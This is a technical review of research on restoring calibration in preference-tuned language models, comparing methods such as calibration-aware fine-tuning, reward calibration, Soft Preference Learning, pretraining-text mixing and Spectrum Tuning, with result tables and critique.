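In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute miscalibration to preference collapse, which Xiao had analysed a year earlier. They argue that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses will also put nearly all of it on one letter in a multiple-choice question with options A to D, whether or not that letter is right. This explanation is plausible but informal, since they don't derive how training on pairs of chat responses changes the probabilities of exam answers.

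Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, starts from the finished assistant because outsiders often can't access earlier versions. They trained it on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and a science test, using the log loss of the correct letter. Despite the name, the version they report has no calibration term, because adding one made little difference. The method is therefore SFT on labelled questions, and its effect comes from the log loss.

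A second, regularised version is designed for higher accuracy. It also trains the model to predict the text of each question and adds a penalty for the squared difference between the model's confidence and a target. The target is the share of correct answers among training questions in the same confidence group.

The table gives the ECE for four tuned models, three of them trained with DPO. "Inside" means 2,000 new questions from the same three sources, and "outside" means ARC-Challenge, a different set of science questions.

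| Model and test | Before | One temperature | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, inside | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B, inside | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Olmo 2 7B, inside | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B, inside | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, outside | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.081 |
| Vicuna-7B, outside | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
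| Olmo 2 7B, outside | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 | 0.078 |
| Mistral-7B, outside | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 | 0.073 |

The simpler version beat a single temperature on all four models inside the domain but on only two of the four outside it. On a stricter measure, which checks the probability of every letter and not just the chosen one, the temperature had the lower error for all four models inside the domain. The temperature therefore gave much of the benefit without changing the weights.

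Fine-tuning raised accuracy, which adjusting the temperature can't do, by one to four percentage points inside the domain and two to nine outside it. The assistants also kept their conversational quality. When GPT-4 compared replies from before and after fine-tuning, it chose the fine-tuned model's between 46% and 62% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues picked these models because they were badly calibrated. They left out Meta's own tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B because it was already reasonably well calibrated in their tests. This made the test harder, but it also means the average assistant has less to gain than these models.

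### Whether accuracy limits calibration

Xiao and colleagues divide models into two regimes by accuracy. The threshold is the highest accuracy among all models with zero calibration error. Models below it are "calibratable", meaning that they can reach zero calibration error without losing accuracy, while models above it are "non-calibratable" and have to trade accuracy against calibration. They place ordinary tuned models in the calibratable regime and the regularised models in the non-calibratable one.

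The threshold makes more sense as a limit on what a particular architecture and training method can reach. It can't be a mathematical limit on confidence scores, because any model would have an ECE of zero if its confidence in every answer equaled its average accuracy. Xiao and colleagues leave open how to find the threshold.

The regularised models became more accurate but less well calibrated than the simpler ones. A more ordinary explanation for this is that the calibration target comes from accuracy on the training questions. Once a model has learned those answers, its training accuracy overstates how well it will do on new questions, so training towards the target makes it overconfident.

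The accuracy gains are odd. The regularised version improved by 17 to 23 percentage points on new questions inside the domain, but by only 2 to 8 points on ARC-Challenge. Three thousand training questions can't contain most of the facts that the new questions test. The models may have learned regularities in how the in-domain datasets were built, or some training and test questions may overlap.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, show that SFT on labelled questions can also cause overconfidence. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on six mixtures of questions it could already answer and questions it could not. Calibration got worse as the share of familiar questions rose. With only familiar questions, test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps while confidence kept increasing.

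Both results are consistent with what log loss rewards. An answer key gives each question one correct letter, so a model that has memorised the training questions minimises its loss on them by being certain. The loss favours calibration on new questions only while the model does about as well on them as on the training questions. A short run of this training can therefore improve an overconfident assistant's calibration, even though the same training would make a well-calibrated assistant overconfident.

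Removing familiar questions does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues dropped a quarter of them, calibration improved on one dataset and worsened on another. Their method, CogCalib, keeps the questions. It treats those with a low loss as familiar and adds a loss term that discourages extreme confidence on them. This reduced the expected calibration error of Llama3-8B by an average of 57% compared with standard supervised fine-tuning.

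### Reward models that favour confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, examined whether reward models cause language models to overstate their confidence in words. They attached a random confidence score to existing responses, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and used reward models to compare two copies of the same response that differed only in that score. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when raters had rejected the response, so training against them teaches a model to state high confidence whether or not its answer is good.

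Their first correction, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on pairs with these scores attached. Its loss is

−log σ( R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low) ) − log σ( R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high) ).

This rewards high confidence in responses that raters chose and low confidence in those they rejected. The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement from a response, scores the rest, and then computes

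reward = r + 2 · (r − m) · (s − 0.5),

where r is that score, m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one. For a response one point below average, the signs are reversed.

Neither method needs an answer key, because both use the reward model to judge answers. But the reward model reflects the preferences of raters, who can be wrong about facts. The PPO-C formula also isn't a proper scoring rule. It is linear in s, so a model that maximised it would state either full confidence or none, and never 60%. A reward of 1 − (s − c)², with c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, would be highest on average when s matched the chance of being right, but computing c requires an answer key.

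The table shows the ECE of stated confidence for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first. The third column is a control that used the same confidence prompts as PPO-M but kept the original reward model.

| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
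| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

The control is the best evidence for the diagnosis. With the original reward model, training the model to state its confidence made calibration worse than ordinary PPO on five of the six tests, while the corrected reward improved it on all six. Accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of ordinary PPO.

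Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as damaging calibration compared with SFT, but their Llama results are less clear. ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, including those from a second set of runs in which the model reasoned first. In each of those nine, the fall was no larger than the rise in accuracy, as one would expect if the model kept stating about the same confidence but got more answers right.

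The corrections also did little to help the Llama model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Averaged over the six tests in the table, the chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 55% for PPO, 56% for PPO-M and 54% for PPO-C, where guessing would give 50%. The models mostly became less confident on right and wrong answers alike, and not always by enough. After PPO-C, Llama still stated about 90% confidence on GSM8K when answering directly, but got only 10% of the problems right.

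A version for DPO did better. It adds the two confidence comparisons to the usual loss and continues training a Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO. The ECE fell from 0.291 to 0.104 on TruthfulQA and from 0.177 to 0.051 on CommonsenseQA, but rose slightly on SciQ. The average chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one rose from 55% to 61%.

Conversational quality did not fall much in any of these trials. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Llama scored 10.0 after SFT, 14.6 after PPO, 14.1 after PPO-M and 13.7 after PPO-C. The DPO version raised Mistral's score from 13.4 to 15.9. The trials measured calibration only from the confidence the models stated, so they don't show whether the probabilities behind the answers became better calibrated.

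### Soft Preference Learning on multiple-choice tests

Slocum and colleagues designed Soft Preference Learning to increase diversity by giving entropy its own weight, but they also tested its calibration. They trained versions of an SFT Mistral-7B model with different entropy weights α, keeping β at 0.1, and measured the probabilities of the answer letters on TruthfulQA and MMLU. Standard DPO made calibration much worse than it was after SFT. Calibration improved as α rose, and soon became better than the SFT model's. With α slightly above β, accuracy was also a little higher than with DPO.

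The theory predicts the improvement in calibration but gives little reason to credit the new objective for it. At the optimum, the method raises each whole response's probability under DPO to the power β/α and renormalizes. When the response is a single letter, this is the same as sampling at a temperature of α/β. With α = 0.2, a 95:5 split becomes 81:19, and ordinary DPO at a temperature of 2 gives the same result. The new objective has an advantage only for longer responses, where changing the temperature token by token differs from rescaling whole responses. Because rescaling never changes which letter is most probable, the small accuracy gains must come from the training process.

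The objective doesn't use correct answers either. A larger α lowers confidence whether or not the model was overconfident, so a developer still needs some labelled questions to know when to stop raising it.

### Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

OpenAI made the earliest and most direct attempt to protect text prediction when it trained InstructGPT. RLHF lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. For every response the model generated in training, it also learned from eight examples of the text used to pretrain GPT-3.

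The table shows what this repaired in the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, when the prompt contained no worked examples. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in the next three tests it answers questions about a given text. The tests use different scales, but a higher score is always better.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
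|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| QuAC | 42.6 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Mixing recovered all of the loss on HellaSwag and most of it on three other tests, but only about 15% on DROP. With worked examples in the prompt, it recovered about three quarters of the loss on DROP. Part of the loss that remained without examples may therefore have come from the model's failure to infer what kind of answer was expected.

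Ouyang and colleagues measured the distribution more directly, by testing how evenly the models divided their probability between two almost identical sentences, such as one with "he" and one with "she". The test was for social bias, but its score, an entropy in bits, also shows how much of the spread survived training. For pronouns it was 0.735 in GPT-3, 0.618 after RLHF and 0.737 after RLHF with pretraining text mixed in. A second set of sentences gave 0.410, 0.326 and 0.413. But when the prompt began with an instruction to be polite and unbiased, the mixed model remained narrower than GPT-3 (0.696 against 0.796 for pronouns). The pretraining text seems to have preserved the spread of predictions for plain text but not for text that follows an instruction.

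A stronger KL penalty did not have the same effect. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 100 times its usual value on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and measured the penalty relative to GPT-3. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. This is strong evidence that the damage is a side effect on text the penalty does not cover.

Mixing in pretraining examples slowed the damage but did not remove its cause. With four pretraining examples per response instead of eight, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training. When the researchers trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

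Labellers liked the mixed models about as much as the others, but the smallest mixed model was much less truthful than its RLHF-only counterpart. On TruthfulQA, 19% of the small GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 52% after RLHF and 29% when pretraining text was mixed in. For the largest model, mixing in pretraining text lowered the figure only from 75% to 69%. A small model may be less able to avoid repeating misconceptions from web text.

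### Training on many answers to the same question

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses the log loss differently. It starts from a base model rather than an assistant and replaces the usual post-training with training on tasks that have many valid answers. Its more than 90 tasks include surveys, poems in a set form and draws from random distributions. Each training example contains a task description followed by many answers in random order, often all from the same person.

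The model learns to predict each answer in turn. It predicts the first from the description alone, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of answers. It can adjust later predictions based on the answers it has already seen. Training lasts for one pass through the data, which limits the memorisation that made models overconfident in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

The table gives the average log loss on tasks from sources outside the training data. The first three rows cover one person's answers to the World Values Survey. The losses in the last three rows are much larger because they cover whole prompts that people typed to chatbots.

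| Task and model | Base | Spectrum Tuning | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, Gemma 3 12B | 1.50 | 1.36 | 4.10 |
| Survey, Qwen3 14B | 1.74 | 1.48 | 4.35 |
| Survey, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57 | 1.42 | 1.76 |
| Chatbot prompts, Gemma 3 12B | 69.4 | 70.2 | 117 |
| Chatbot prompts, Qwen3 14B | 68.2 | 69.1 | 97.8 |
| Chatbot prompts, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 77.6 |

For Gemma, the survey losses correspond to a typical probability for the person's actual answer of 22% under the base model, 26% after Spectrum Tuning and less than 2% under the developer's assistant. Across all 15 multiple-choice comparisons, Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than the base model in 14 and tied in one. It also had the best calibration of the three versions in nine of the 15.

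Some of that gain probably comes from format. A base model puts some probability on text that isn't a valid answer, and training on a fixed layout removes it. Accuracy doesn't depend on that probability, and it was higher than the base model's in only three of the 15 comparisons, lower in two and tied in ten. On free text, Spectrum Tuning mostly matched the base model, with 28 ties, four improvements and one decline.

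Even a tie shows that training after pretraining doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting human text, if the examples vary as people do. But Spectrum Tuning uses no preference objective, so these results don't show that a model can learn what raters like without getting worse at prediction. Sorensen and colleagues offer an alternative to the usual assistant for jobs such as simulating a population. A developer who wanted both an assistant and a simulator would have to combine the methods or keep two models.

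### What the repairs cost

Calibration is easy to improve when the questions have an answer key. Xiao and colleagues did it with a few thousand labelled questions and two graphics processors, and fitting a temperature takes even less computing. Neither method helps much without a key, as with free-text medical advice. Xiao and colleagues scored only answer letters, but Wang and colleagues also tested CogCalib on open-ended questions with known answers. Reward calibration needs no labels, but developers have to retrain the reward model or change how the reward is computed, and the result depends on how well raters recognise a good answer. Soft Preference Learning needs no new comparisons, but developers need some labelled questions to choose the entropy weight, and too high a weight lowers the reward.

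Training on text prediction takes longer. The eightfold mixture doubled InstructGPT's training time. Ouyang and colleagues saw signs that a ratio of 32 would produce responses people liked better, but training would have taken several times as long. The method also needs a sample of the pretraining text, which outsiders usually don't have, although similar public text might work instead.

Keeping the base model alongside the tuned one requires no compromise in training, but the extra computing and storage depend on how the base model is used. Setting a temperature requires running it only once over a batch of questions. In Kang and colleagues' system for simulating human speakers, the base model has to run for every utterance, so the operator must store and serve both models.

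It is unclear whether a different preference objective would protect text prediction. The main experiments on Soft Preference Learning, reward calibration and calibration-aware fine-tuning do not include perplexity on ordinary text. Slocum and colleagues report a cross-entropy, but it measures how likely the tuned model's responses are under the reference model, not how well the tuned model predicts what people write. Ouyang and colleagues monitored the loss on pretraining text but judged the repair mainly by benchmark scores. Baldelli and colleagues measured perplexity on varied text, but they were retraining finished assistants on random numbers, not changing a preference objective. A direct test would run standard DPO and Soft Preference Learning from the same SFT model, each with and without pretraining text, and compare how well the four resulting models predict articles published after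 training.
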